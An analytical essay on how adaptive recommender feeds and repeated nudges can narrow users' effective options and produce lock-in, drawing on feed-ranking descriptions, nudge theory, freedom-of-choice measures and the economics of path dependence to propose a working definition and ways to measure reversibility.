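# Reversibility and Gradual Lock-in of User Behaviour under Adaptive Recommendation and Nudging

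## Recommenders, nudges and systems that adapt to the user

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user based on predictions of how they will respond. Recommenders pick the posts in a social media feed, the next song on a streaming service and the products on a shop's front page. A nudge is a change in how choices are presented that steers people's behaviour without forbidding an option or much changing its cost. The usual example is a default setting. Recommenders come from computer science and nudges from behavioural economics, but much everyday software now belongs to both fields. An adaptive influence system is a recommender or nudging system that adjusts how it steers the user based on their responses.

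A system that adapts to its user learns from what the person does and then shapes what they do next. Over months or years, it may narrow what the person sees, does and even wants, without forbidding anything. The narrowing may persist after the influence stops or the user tries to get out of it, which is roughly what lock-in means. Whether a user can undo such changes depends a good deal on how the software works.

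### How a feed is made

The social network X (2026) publishes the code behind its For You feed, with a description of each step. When a user opens the feed, the software fetches the user's recent engagement history (what the user liked, replied to, shared and so on) and account data such as the list of accounts the user follows. It then gathers candidate posts, some of them recent posts from followed accounts and the rest found by searching the whole network. For this search, a model converts the user's history and every post into lists of numbers and retrieves the posts whose numbers are closest to the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from an account the user has blocked or muted.

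For each post that survives, a neural network estimates the probability of fifteen different responses, among them a like, a reply, a click, a pause to read, a press of "Not interested" and a block. The software combines the estimates into one number:

score = Σ (weight of the response × probability of the response)

The ranking score gives positive weights to likes and shares and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. Suppose, using invented figures, that a like counts 1, a reply 5 and a block −40. A pleasant post with a predicted 10% chance of a like, 2% of a reply and 0.1% of a block scores 0.16. A quarrelsome post with a 4% chance of a like, 8% of a reply and 0.5% of a block scores 0.24 and ranks higher, although the user is five times as likely to block its author. Even if the predictions are perfectly accurate, the order still depends on the weights the operator chooses. The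 system then makes a few adjustments, including lowering the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, and fills the feed with the highest-scoring posts.

Other large feeds follow much the same order. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes as input up to 1,000 of the posts that most recently appeared in a member's feed, along with what the member did about each. It mainly predicts whether the member will linger on a new post and whether they will like, comment on or share it. LinkedIn then combines the predictions using weights and applies business rules last. *E2E-GRec* (2025) describes the general pattern as narrowing billions of items to a small subset, ranking that subset, and then reordering it for purposes such as diversity, fairness and revenue.

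The software logs whether a user reacts to an item or scrolls past it. The log becomes part of the history that the model reads at a later request, so one person's feed can shift without any retraining. The log also becomes training data, and retraining on it changes the model for everybody, at a different speed. LinkedIn retrains daily. *CS3* (2026) puts the usual delay between showing an item and running an updated model at half an hour to an hour, and calls the practice widespread in industry. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) says the streaming service Yandex Music deploys new model weights every ten minutes, with a median of 45 minutes from a listener's action to an updated model. *Memory Layer* (2026) describes a system that delivers some of its learned parameters to the live service within about 21 seconds.

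In the Yandex case, listeners do little except keep listening or skip. The company tested its model on a smart-speaker stream that starts playing before anyone has named an artist, genre or mood. This single model replaced more than fifteen candidate generators and the ranking models behind them, and total listening time rose by 6.3%.

### Explicit and implicit signals

Explicit signals are deliberate statements to the system, such as "Not interested", a rating or a survey answer. Implicit signals are behaviour from which the system infers interest, such as watch time, clicks and skips. A like falls somewhere between the two, since people also like a post to please its author.

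On X, when a user blocks an author, the filters remove that author's posts whatever the model predicts. "Not interested" is missing from the published list of filters but is one of the fifteen responses the model predicts, so pressing it presumably makes similar posts less likely without ruling them out.

Engineers have to decide how to interpret implicit signals. In the short-video system behind *RECAP* (2026), a view counts as effective if it lasts more than seven seconds or reaches the end of the video. Any other video that appeared on the screen counts as a negative. A user who puts the phone down after five seconds to answer the door therefore produces the same record as one who found the video tedious. Music has the opposite problem because the stream keeps playing while the listener does something else, so a track that wasn't skipped may not have been heard.

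Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports how accurately the company inferred viewers' interests. Meta asked randomly chosen viewers to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well the video they had just watched matched their interests, and compared the answers with its existing rules for inferring interest. The rules had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that viewers confirmed fewer than half of the matches the rules identified. A model trained on the survey answers reached 63.2%, so more than a third of its supposed matches were still wrong. Meta uses the new model's score as only one of several inputs to its ranking.

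*Taking the Person Seriously* (Greene, Shmueli and Ray, 2023) describes how personalisation moved away from asking users what they want. Early systems encoded expert knowledge, later ones asked users for ratings, and their successors collected clicks, scrolls and reading time instead, because these are far more plentiful. In the paper's account, the last stage is adaptive control of the user's surroundings to meet business goals. The overall direction seems right, though Meta still surveys its users. Survey answers remain scarce compared with behavioural data, so engineers use them to correct what they infer from that data rather than to replace it.

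### The next click and the longer run

The score in the X example is based on the immediate responses a post is likely to get. A system can also pursue longer-term rewards, usually through reinforcement learning. In this method, software takes actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, that earns the most reward over a series of interactions.

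*RecoMind* (2025) compares two ways of ranking videos on a video platform, in a test on 40 million users. The baseline ranked videos by the predicted chance that the user would save each one. The alternative ranked them by their expected value for the rest of the session. Under the alternative, people watched 8.85% more videos, and watches of at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%. The reward covered only the current session, so even the alternative optimised over a fairly short period.

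Pinterest has tried to look past the session. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, write the ideal objective as the expected value of

Σ γᵗ Rₜ

where Rₜ is 1 if the user comes back within a set period after recommendation t and 0 otherwise, and γ, a number no greater than 1, makes later returns count for less. Nobody can optimise this directly with much success. Returns are rare events, they come late, and it is hard to say which of many recommendations brought the user back.

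The Pinterest team looked for early signs to use as proxies for later increases in activity. They took users who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks, and examined which behaviours on the following day preceded a jump to at least three days a week in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of these users made the jump. Saving items and exploring a subject in depth were good signs. Light browsing over many topics also looked like a good sign, but it became a bad one when the team controlled for how much each user had seen. The ranking models now receive rewards for the good signs and penalties for bad ones, such as opening an item and abandoning it within a second.

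In this work, "long-term" means that the user returns. That is probably a better target than the next click, because Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that optimising for immediate reactions can make feeds more uniform and drive people away. But it measures attachment to the service, and a person can return every day to something they would rather use less. Once the reward covers later behaviour, the system can also be rewarded for changing what the user will do next week.

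### Nudges and hypernudges

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" in their 2008 book of that name. They call the setting in which a person makes a decision "choice architecture", and a nudge is any feature of that setting that predictably alters behaviour without removing any option or significantly changing economic incentives. *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge* (Mills, 2022) quotes a further condition that summaries often omit, which is that the intervention "must be easy and cheap to avoid". Sunstein writes elsewhere that reminders, warnings, satnavs and default rules qualify, while taxes, subsidies and fines do not. In a passage that The New York Review of Books quotes, he contrasts a school cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level, which is a nudge, with one that bans junk food, which is not.

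Much of the case for nudging rests on that condition. If people can shrug a nudge off, those who dislike it lose very little.

In *'Hypernudge'* (2016), Karen Yeung examines nudging by software. A driver can take a speed hump fast and put up with the jolt, and can also ignore an instruction from Google Maps to turn left. After the missed turn, however, Google Maps calculates a new route from the car's new position and issues another instruction. Yeung calls this a hypernudge, a nudge that software personalises and continually updates. The updating runs in three directions. First, the software changes the person's choices in response to their behaviour and circumstances. Second, it sends data about the person back to the designer, who can store it and use it for something else. Third, it changes the choices in response to trends across the whole population of users. Yeung argues that the result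 is "nimble, unobtrusive and highly potent", but her paper is legal and philosophical and does not measure that potency.

Mills thinks personalisation is the less important half of the hypernudge idea. He points to an American scheme that texted school students about their applications for financial aid, with different messages for those who had not started, those halfway through and those who had finished. The scheme needed only a short script on an existing text-message system, and few people would see anything new in it. Mills thinks a hypernudge is distinctive because it is a whole system of nudges that change quickly in response to feedback. This makes it harder to meet Thaler and Sunstein's condition that a nudge be easy and cheap to avoid. Unlike a speed hump, "hypernudges follow" the user, and each refusal brings another attempt. Each attempt may be easy and cheap to avoid even though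 the series is neither. He argues that the way to escape is to leave the service, which on Facebook or TikTok also means losing contact with the people there. This is too strong as a general rule, since even X lets users mute and block, but it fairly describes a service whose settings do not affect the steering itself.

In *Invisible Influence*, the philosopher Daniel Susser imagines a cafeteria that arranges its food differently for each person who walks in. Websites and apps routinely do this with the choices they present. Susser calls them adaptive choice architectures, settings for decisions that software fits to each person and adjusts over time, using what it has recorded about them. His main worry is that people do not notice. Someone who is used to a tool pays attention to the task instead, as a carpenter attends to the nail and not the hammer, and so misses influence that works through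 the tool. Susser defines manipulation as hidden influence. Mills is less sure that the influence depends on being hidden, because several studies have found that ordinary nudges still work when people know about them. No one had tested this on hypernudges when he wrote.

### What adaptation adds to a fixed default

A fitness app might send a reminder at eight every evening to go for a walk. A user who dislikes it swipes it away. The same reminder arrives the next evening, no more persuasive than before, and after a while the user barely notices it.

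An adaptive app would instead change how it steers the user in response to their resistance. Suppose the app logs each time the user dismisses its reminder to walk. After a week of refusals, it moves the reminder to lunchtime. When that fails, it shortens the suggested walk from thirty minutes to ten. Then it adds a message that a friend has already been out today. Each version is as easy to swipe away as the original, and each swipe gives the app data for choosing the next one.

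Real apps already do part of this. Susser retells a case in which Garmin's fitness app responded to a day with fewer steps than usual by showing a graph of the decline beside "10 Healthy Work Habits", one of which was an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. The app was reacting to the drop in steps, not to a refusal by the user.

Changing course when the user resists is not wrong in itself. A video feed that drops football after a few skips has done what the viewer wanted, and a driver who misses a turn is usually glad of the new route. But the driver chose the destination, whereas the fitness app's goal was chosen by its designer. If the software is rewarded only for walks, it never gains by stopping its prompts, unless more prompts would make people delete the app.

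This kind of influence leaves traces in three places: the profile, the surroundings and the person. The profile is the system's data on the user, which here means the record of swipes and whatever the software infers from it. The surroundings are the user's follows, subscriptions and contacts, such as a walking group joined at the app's suggestion. X's software reads the engagement history and the list of followed accounts as separate inputs, so clearing one would leave the other unchanged. The person has habits, beliefs and wants, which no setting can directly reset. Susser describes how Uber first showed its drivers coloured maps of demand with the exact bonus for each area, and in October 2015 removed the figures but kept the colours. Drivers had learned to head for the red zones when the map showed what the trip would pay, and the redesigned map still made use of that habit without the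 figures.

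## How options can shrink when nothing is forbidden

A music service that offers fifty million songs when a user joins will probably offer at least as many ten years later. Each song is a formal option, meaning the user is allowed to play it. Far fewer are effective options, meaning the user is likely to notice them and can play them with ordinary effort. A recommender can greatly change a user's effective options without changing the formal ones.

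Suppose someone gets their local news from a general feed. After they scroll past a few reports on the town council, the feed stops showing these reports. They can still find them through a menu or by searching, but this takes several steps and they rarely bother. A year later they have forgotten the name of the local paper. When the council proposes something they do care about, they can't follow the argument in time to object, or the paper has closed for lack of readers. All this can happen without anyone forbidding anything. Putting council reports back in the feed would help someone who had merely stopped seeing them, but it would do little for someone who could no longer follow them and nothing for readers whose paper had closed.

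### Counting options

To say how much freedom this person has lost, one needs a way to measure it. Economists have approached the problem by comparing sets of options and asking which set offers more freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), started from three axioms:

- All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
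- Adding a second option to a single option increases freedom.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Together, these assumptions leave counting options as the only way to compare sets, even though each sounds harmless. The sets {a} and {b} rank equally because each has one option. Adding c to both makes {a, c} rank equally with {b, c}. Similarly, {c} ranks equally with {d}, and adding b to both makes {b, c} rank equally with {b, d}. So any two pairs rank equally, and repeating this step gives the same result for larger sets of equal size. But {a, b} offers more than {a}, so after adding c to both, {a, b, c} offers more than {a, c}. A larger set therefore always ranks higher, whatever options it contains.

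Pattanaik and Xu thought this too naive to accept. *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004) retells their counterexample. Under the axioms, a person who can travel only by train has as much freedom as one who can travel only in a blue car. If each also gets a red car, the axioms still rank them equal, although the first can now choose between a train and a car, and the second only between two colours of car.

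Counting options is a poor way to measure a user's freedom in a feed. If all formally available options count, ranking never affects freedom, because the catalogue stays the same. If only the items on the screen count, replacing ten posts on different subjects with twenty clips of one football match doubles the user's freedom.

Pattanaik and Xu suspected that the axiom about adding the same option to both sets was responsible for ranking sets by counting their options. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, instead blames the axiom that all single-option sets are equal. He weakens the other two axioms and shows that some version of counting still follows, though options beyond a certain number may add nothing. Foster's explanation seems better here, because someone whose only option is a song they love is better placed than someone whose only option is a song they hate. A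 measure that treats the two as equal is unlikely to rank larger sets well.

### Weighing value and diversity

If the user's preferences are known, we can instead value a set of options by the best one in it. By this measure, a recommender that picks out the user's favourite song and hides all the others leaves the user no worse off. This is roughly the argument for having recommenders at all, and it works when those preferences are also fixed.

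Foster's own proposal compares sets of options for people who don't yet know what they will want. One set offers at least as much "effective freedom" as another if, for every preference the person might turn out to have, its best option is at least as good as the other set's best. His example is Kamala, a fan of Bollywood films who wants dancing and no fights on some nights, and fights and no dancing on others. Her two moods rank four films in opposite orders. A choice between the two films at the extremes offers her more freedom than a choice between the two in the middle, because it contains her favourite for either kind of night. If Kamala mostly opened a video app on dance nights, the app might learn to show her only dance films. This would take nothing from her on those nights, but she would find no suitable film on the others.

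Foster's term refers to uncertainty about what a person will want, whereas effective options are defined by whether the user notices them and how much effort they take to choose. The two ideas are compatible because his test can be applied to the options a user is likely to find. But the test cannot rank two sets of options when one is better for one mood and worse for another. It also depends on a list of preferences the person might have, and an adaptive system may alter that list. If the app trained Kamala out of wanting fight films, their absence would no longer count as a loss.

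Van Hees argues that preferences matter to how valuable freedom is but aren't needed to measure how much of it someone has, so he tries to measure the diversity of their options instead. The simplest way is to take the distance between the two most different options. This has the odd result that someone allowed to voice only the two most extreme political opinions has as much freedom of speech as someone who can also voice every opinion in between.

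Van Hees therefore keeps the idea of adding one option at a time, but lets an addition count for more the further it is from what the set already contains. This leads to a contradiction. Suppose the options are holidays of one, two, three and four weeks, and distance is measured from a new option to the nearest one in the set. A single option offers no choice, so {1} and {4} rank equally. If a three-week holiday is added to each, {1, 3} offers more than {3, 4}, because three is further from one than from four. A two-week holiday is one week from the nearest option in both sets, so adding it keeps the ranking the same, and {1, 2, 3} offers more than {2, 3, 4}. But if the two-week holiday is added before the three-week one, {2, 3, 4} offers more than {1, 2, 3}. Measuring distance to the furthest option instead also leads to a contradiction. Van Hees mentions other theories of diversity that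 avoid the problem, but they start from different assumptions.

A further suggestion of Foster's is closer to what a feed does. An option need not be simply in or out of a set. It can belong to a degree, from 0 to 1, and the measure of freedom becomes

F = Σ f(vᵢ)

where vᵢ is the degree to which option i is available and f converts this into how available it is for the person concerned. Foster offers as a conjecture that axioms like Pattanaik and Xu's would lead to this formula. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a song on the opening screen counts 0.9 and a song the user would have to search for by name counts 0.001. A catalogue with ten songs on the screen and 990 behind the search box scores 9.99. It has a thousand formal options and is worth about ten.

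The formula still counts twenty clips of one match as twenty options, so it should be used with a measure of diversity. No single number seems sufficient. In practice, it is probably enough to report how easily a user can reach an item, how much the reachable items differ, and whether they include things the user might want on another day.

### What makes a nudge easy to resist

Thaler and Sunstein require a nudge to be "easy and cheap to avoid", but admit they have no clear definition of "easily avoided". The philosopher Yashar Saghai supplies one in *Salvaging the concept of nudge* (2013). On his account, an influence preserves freedom of choice only if it keeps all the existing options or adds to them, and the person could also easily have declined to do what it urges.

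For Saghai, an influence is easy to resist only if the person can become aware of the pressure and hold back the response it triggers, and nothing in the influence or the circumstances makes this much harder. Time pressure, stress, fatigue, anxiety and distraction can all make it much harder. When an influence is aimed at a group, the standard is what an average member can manage. His example of an influence that people can resist, but not easily, is a television advertisement for a medicine in which a monotonous voice reads out the side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people. He calls such an influence a "behavioural prod" because it exerts substantial control without removing any option.

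The requirement of awareness is disputed. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, describe Jacob, whose employer has secretly had the unhealthy snacks in the canteen moved to eye level. Jacob has avoided such food for years, and he looks past it and finds something healthy without suspecting anything. It is hard to deny that he resisted the nudge easily. In a reply to other critics, Saghai (2013), in *The concept of nudge and its moral significance*, partly supports this view by accepting that people often control themselves through automatic habits. But Jacob already had a firm goal, and a person who opens a feed with nothing particular in mind has less to help them resist.

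De Marco and Douglas explicitly limit their argument to single nudges aimed at individuals, but an adaptive system sends the same person a series of nudges.

### Thirty prompts

The defence of an adaptive system that only nudges can be set out in three steps:

1. Each nudge is easy to resist.
2. A sequence of such nudges is therefore easy to resist.
3. So the user loses no option.

A sequence of nudges can be hard to resist even if each nudge is easy to resist. Suppose a user has switched off personalised recommendations, and the app regularly asks them to switch these back on. If the user refuses each prompt with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that the opt-out survives n prompts is 0.9ⁿ. This is below one half after seven prompts and about 0.04 after thirty. A user who refuses 99% of the time and gets one prompt a day has less than a 3% chance of lasting a year.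 To have a 90% chance of getting through thirty prompts, a user would need to refuse each one with a probability of about 0.9965.

Being able to refuse a prompt once doesn't mean being able to refuse thirty in a row. Most people can easily type a word correctly, but very few can type a whole book without a mistake. Someone who wants to keep an opt-out has to be attentive at every prompt, including the one that arrives when they are tired or trying to get to something else. A defender could reply that Saghai's test concerns what people can do, not what they probably will do, but would still have to show that the user could refuse all thirty times, not just any one of them.

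The sum also depends on a design in which a refusal lasts only until the next prompt but acceptance is permanent. If instead, in each period, a user who has given in switches back with probability r and a user who is opted out gives in with probability q, then in the long run the user is opted out for a share r/(q + r) of the time. With q at 0.1, that share is one half if r is also 0.1, but about 9% if the setting is hard to find and r falls to 0.01.

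Independence is the weakest assumption in the calculation. People may harden with repetition, as with the walking reminder that the user barely notices after a while, or they may tire. They also differ, so an average refusal rate of 90% could come from a group in which most people never give in. The results are far apart:

| How users respond | Still opted out after 10 prompts | After 30 prompts |
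|---|---|---|
| Every user refuses each prompt with probability 0.9 | 35% | 4% |
| The chance of giving in starts at 0.1 and halves after each refusal | 81% | 81% |
| The chance of refusing starts at 0.9 and falls by one percentage point each time | 21% | 0.02% |
| Nine users in ten always refuse and the tenth always accepts | 90% | 90% |

Repetition does not always wear people down. If resistance hardens quickly enough, most users keep the opt-out however long the prompts continue. An adaptive system makes this less likely because it can replace a prompt that a user has learned to ignore. Repeated prompts can also tire users, which weakens their resistance. Fatigue is one of the circumstances that Saghai's test rules out, so the thirtieth prompt can fail the test even if an identically worded first prompt passed.

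An experiment by Kessler and Roth (2025), reported in *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, offers some evidence on what happens when people are asked again. Participants could change their real organ donor status in a laboratory. Requiring them to answer yes or no worked no better than an opt-in form. All of them had faced the question before, and WWNO (2015), a public radio station, reported that simply asking again led many to say yes. Some may have thought about it in the meantime and changed their minds, which is a good reason to let people reconsider. The experiment doesn't show anyone being worn down, and one further request is very different from thirty. But it does suggest that some people who refuse once will later agree, at least for this decision.

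### Jazz, betting and a strict filter

Imagine a woman who listens to pop and has no opinion about jazz. Her music feed adds a jazz track, she lets it play, and more follow. After a year she loves jazz and listens to little else. Saghai's test is whether she could easily have resisted if she had not wanted to listen. It is hard to apply at the start, when she had no wish either way. Saghai at first denied that such influences count as nudges, and later accepted that they may or may not be easy to resist.

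Asking about her effective options is more useful. She now knows musicians by name and can find the clubs where they play. If pop is still easy to find, she has more effective options than before, even though she listens to a narrower range of music. She would have lost something if the feed had stopped offering anything else and she had forgotten what she used to enjoy.

Suppose a football fan has never placed a bet. His feed adds posts about odds to the match reports, then tipsters, then offers of a free first bet. He starts betting, and by the end of the season he can hardly follow a match online without seeing an invitation to bet on it. At the start he was as indifferent to betting as the woman was to jazz, so the resistibility test is no more help here than in her case. But he would now like to stop, and on match days he doesn't manage to.

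*Recommender Systems, Autonomy and User Engagement* (2023) distinguishes what engages people from what they want to want, an idea that goes back to the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin. The football fan wants to bet but wishes he didn't, and a system that learns from clicks records only that he wants to bet. His position is also worse than Kamala's, because betting when he is in the mood uses up money he needs when he isn't. In his reply to critics, Saghai borrows the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's term "fecund" for options that open up further options, such as a choice of university. Savings are fecund in this sense, so when the fan loses his, he can no longer pay for a course or move to another city, though nobody has forbidden either.

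This comparison need not express disapproval of betting. Someone who bets small sums, enjoys it and can give it up for a month has lost no more than the jazz lover. A jazz lover who spends the rent on rare records is in much the same trouble as the football fan.

In the last case, a woman sets a strict filter that blocks everything to do with gambling and limits her feed to thirty friends. She has fewer effective options than either of the others, as she intended. Saghai discusses a similar arrangement in which patients deposit money with their doctors and get it back in instalments as they meet health goals such as giving up smoking. The arrangement is designed to be hard to resist, and patients choose it for that reason. Grill (2014), in *Expanding the Nudge*, argues more generally that people have preferences about which options they choose from, and that respecting those preferences may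 mean removing some options. Losing effective options is therefore not wrong in itself. The woman chose this loss and knew roughly what it would cover, which would no longer be true if the operator extended the filter to subjects she had never named.

### If all curation excludes

Any selection leaves things out, but nobody thinks a newspaper with perhaps a dozen stories on its front page has taken the rest away from its readers. Saghai accepts that people always choose from a limited set, so he compares their options with those they had before the influence began. For a feed, this means comparing what the user can find and choose with ordinary effort now to what they could before. By this test, most curation does not shrink the user's options. The test is harder to apply to someone who has used the same feed since childhood, because they have no earlier situation to compare with. The best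 substitute may be what similar people can find with a different feed.

More options are not always better. Saghai agrees with one of his critics that removing trivial options can make it easier to decide and can even increase freedom, and he gives the many brands of toothpaste as an example. This justifies cutting forty nearly identical clips in a feed to one, but not cutting options just because that raises engagement. A ranking score built from predicted likes, replies and clicks, such as X's, does not account for whether a post could lead on to something else. An advertisement for an apprenticeship may therefore score lower than a joke and disappear along with the duplicates.

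Search restores only some of the options that a feed stops showing. The jazz lover can use it to find a singer whose name she remembers, but it is little help with options that people have forgotten or never heard of, since they would have to know what to type. Search results may also be steered, because a service can personalise them as well as its feed. Nor does search help the football fan, who wants to see less of something.

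## What lock-in is and what it would mean to reverse it

The term lock-in became popular in economics largely through a story about typewriters. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David asked why computer keyboards still begin with the letters QWERTY. Around 1870, the Milwaukee inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine by trial and error to stop its metal arms from jamming when a typist struck keys in quick succession. By the 1890s other makers had solved the jamming in other ways, and some sold a keyboard whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. The industry still settled on QWERTY within a few years.

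David attributes QWERTY's lock-in to touch typing, which began in the late 1880s on QWERTY machines. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout that offices had, so each choice of QWERTY made the next one more likely. Retraining a typist was expensive, while a manufacturer could rearrange its keys cheaply, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Nobody banned other keyboards, and David describes people in the keyboard market as "free to choose", but he says their behaviour is "held fast in the grip of events long forgotten".

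The economist Brian Arthur modelled this kind of story. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. If one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone joins it, and a small reward for driving on the other side no longer changes anyone's choice. Arthur calls an outcome flexible if an arbitrarily small change in one option's benefit, made at any stage, can still affect how many people choose it later. A locked-in outcome has lost this flexibility. His better-known article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), shows that chance events can lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily the most efficient and is not easily dislodged by ordinary taxes and subsidies.

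The model depends on increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more valuable as more people choose it. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces the figures from one of Arthur's examples. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and technology B is worth 4, so the first person picks A. After fifty people have picked A, it is worth 15 to the next person and B is still worth 4, although B would be worth 19 if those fifty had chosen it instead. A subsidy of 7 would have persuaded the first person to choose B, but persuading the next person would take more than 11.

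### Lasting, inferior and costly to leave

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the typing experiments and reported virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak, the rival layout that David had called superior. David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on Dvorak seemed to pay for itself within ten days. According to Puffert, Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments behind such claims were dubious, and the ergonomic studies they cite put Dvorak's advantage at 6% at most. He adds that they never answered David's account of how QWERTY won. QWERTY may therefore be a good example of an accident that lasted, but not of a costly mistake.

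In a later paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three things that the word lock-in tends to conflate. In the first, a person who parts their hair on the left on a whim may do so for life and lose nothing. In the second, a buyer makes the best choice on the information available but regrets it when better information arrives. In the third, which Liebowitz and Margolis consider the only real failure, people could have known of a better option and gained overall by switching to it, but did not. They call this error "remediable" and think it rare, because somebody can usually make money by correcting it. Their example is the video recorder. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS, which had longer tapes, outsold it within months of arriving. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

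In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000), David replies that he and Arthur used lock-in to mean a "trapping region", a set of states that a system cannot leave without some outside force, and never meant to imply that the result is bad. It may be the best possible result, as good as any other, or one that everyone regrets. He also objects to judging the result by whether escape is worthwhile today, because people might never have needed to escape if things had gone differently at the start.

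Much of this carries over to people who use feeds. A love of jazz that lasts thirty years is not harmful just because it has lasted, and someone who puts up with a mediocre feed because fixing it would take an evening may be making a sensible choice. So it is best to use "lock-in" as a descriptive term and to ask separately whether it does harm.

The optimism of Liebowitz and Margolis applies less well to feeds. It depends on someone knowing of a better option and being able to profit from moving people to it, but a feed's operator usually has the most information about the user and may earn more if nothing changes. Their test also needs a standard that the product does not change. A typist's wish to type quickly does not depend on the keyboard, but the football fan whose feed led him into betting would judge the feed by wants it had helped to form. David's point about costs also applies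 to the fan. If stopping would take a year of counselling and he decides it isn't worth it, that does not make the betting a fair bargain, since he would not have needed counselling if he had never started betting.

### A working definition

For a user of an adaptive system, lock-in is a state, reached through earlier influence, that neither ordinary effort by the user nor withdrawal of the influence undoes. To test for it, one has to name the state, a period of time T and an amount of effort C. The user is locked in if three things are true:

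1. The user is in the state because of the influence, and would probably not be in it otherwise.
2. If the influence stops, the user is still in the state after time T.
3. If the user tries to leave and spends effort up to C, they are still in the state after time T.

The condition about withdrawal excludes some cases in which a user is stuck. For example, a feed might keep showing betting posts whatever the user presses, but stop as soon as the operator turns profiling off. The user has a serious complaint, but the case doesn't meet the condition, because the influence is still active and the operator can end the problem with one change. If the user can turn profiling off in the settings, ordinary effort is enough and they aren't stuck. Some people will get out only if the steering stops while they are also making an effort, so the combination is worth testing too.

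It is hard to decide how much effort counts as ordinary. A reasonable standard is effort that most users of the service could make, and keep up, alongside the rest of their lives, without special skill, paid help, or the loss of something unrelated, such as contact with friends. This is better than requiring only that getting out take no more effort than getting in. Under that rule, a user who drifted into a narrow feed over five years of scrolling would count as free even if leaving took another five. A researcher still has to turn the standard into numbers, perhaps ten minutes in the settings followed by two weeks of skipping unwanted posts. Another might allow an hour and three months, and would probably find fewer people locked in. Neither is wrong, but a figure for how many users are locked in means little unless these limits are reported with it.

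The definition does not require lock-in to be permanent. *Innovation and Lock-in* (Cantner and Vannuccini, 2016) argues that economists still lack a precise formal concept of lock-in, and uses a model of competing technologies to show that a market moving towards domination by one technology can turn back under certain conditions. *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* (Dolfsma and Leydesdorff, 2009) argues that breaking out requires another selecting force besides the market and the technology. For someone locked in to a recommendation feed, that force might be a new law, a worried friend or a broken phone.

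### Habits, tastes and other neighbours

A habit is something a person does with little thought when a familiar situation prompts it, such as opening a video app at breakfast. If deleting the app for a week ends the habit, it was not lock-in. Addiction involves a loss of control that continues despite harm. A gambling addict counts as locked in here if a feed helped cause his addiction, but not if he was already addicted when he first saw the feed. Lock-in can also occur without craving, as when a reader has forgotten the name of the local paper and can no longer follow council business.

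"Filter bubble" usually refers to a feed that shows a person mostly one kind of view or subject. The term describes what they see, not how hard it would be to see something else. Three searches may be enough to broaden a narrow feed. Someone can also watch videos on a hundred subjects and be unable to break a habit of watching for four hours a night.

Learned tastes are harder to separate from lock-in. The jazz lover from the previous section does not want to leave, but the definition depends on whether she could, and that depends on which state is meant. She could stop listening mostly to jazz by putting on pop records instead, but she probably could not stop loving jazz by trying. Since lock-in does not have to be bad, her love of jazz may well count as lock-in.

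Economists and competition lawyers often use "lock-in" to mean the cost of switching between companies, such as losing playlists or purchases. This differs from lock-in of behaviour, since a listener may keep a narrow taste after moving to a rival music service, or broaden it without moving. The two kinds coincide when leaving the company is the only way to escape its steering, as Mills argued about hypernudges.

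Finally, people sometimes deliberately make a state hard to leave. The woman who blocks everything to do with gambling may choose a filter that she cannot remove for a year. That state would survive both withdrawal and effort, but she chose it herself. It would be different if a series of prompts had worn her down until she agreed.

### What can be undone, and where

The Apple IIc computer had a switch that instantly changed its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak. David mentions doubts that people would use it often. The switch made the machine's layout reversible, but it did not change the typing habits people had already learned.

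Adaptive influence calls for the same separation. Reversibility means how far, how fast and at what cost a change can be undone, and the answers can differ for the profile, the surroundings and the person. Take a woman who has watched dieting videos for two years. Her viewing history is full of them. She follows sixty dieting accounts and belongs to a group chat with people she met through them, and she counts the calories in every meal. One evening she decides she has had enough and clears her history. With invented but plausible details, her position might be this:

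| | How far she gets | How long it takes | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | The viewing history is empty | One minute | A few days of poor recommendations |
| Surroundings | She unfollows all sixty accounts but stays in the chat | An afternoon | Awkward questions from two friends |
| Person | She counts at some meals instead of all | A year | Repeated effort, with relapses |

If the company tested only its reset button, it would report that she had escaped the lock-in completely within a minute. But if she only cleared her history, she would still get dieting videos from the accounts she follows, and her history would start filling up again.

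The reverse can also happen. Another person may lose interest in dieting after a holiday and still get diet videos for months, because the profile still reflects the old interest. Averaging measurements from the three places into one score would hide both problems.

### Hysteresis

A system shows hysteresis when removing the cause of a change does not return the system to its earlier state. The idea comes from the study of magnetism, where an iron nail can stay slightly magnetic after a strong magnet is taken away. Cantner and Vannuccini quote a definition from economics, "permanent effects of a temporary stimulus". Economists have applied the idea to unemployment that stays high after the shock that caused it has passed.

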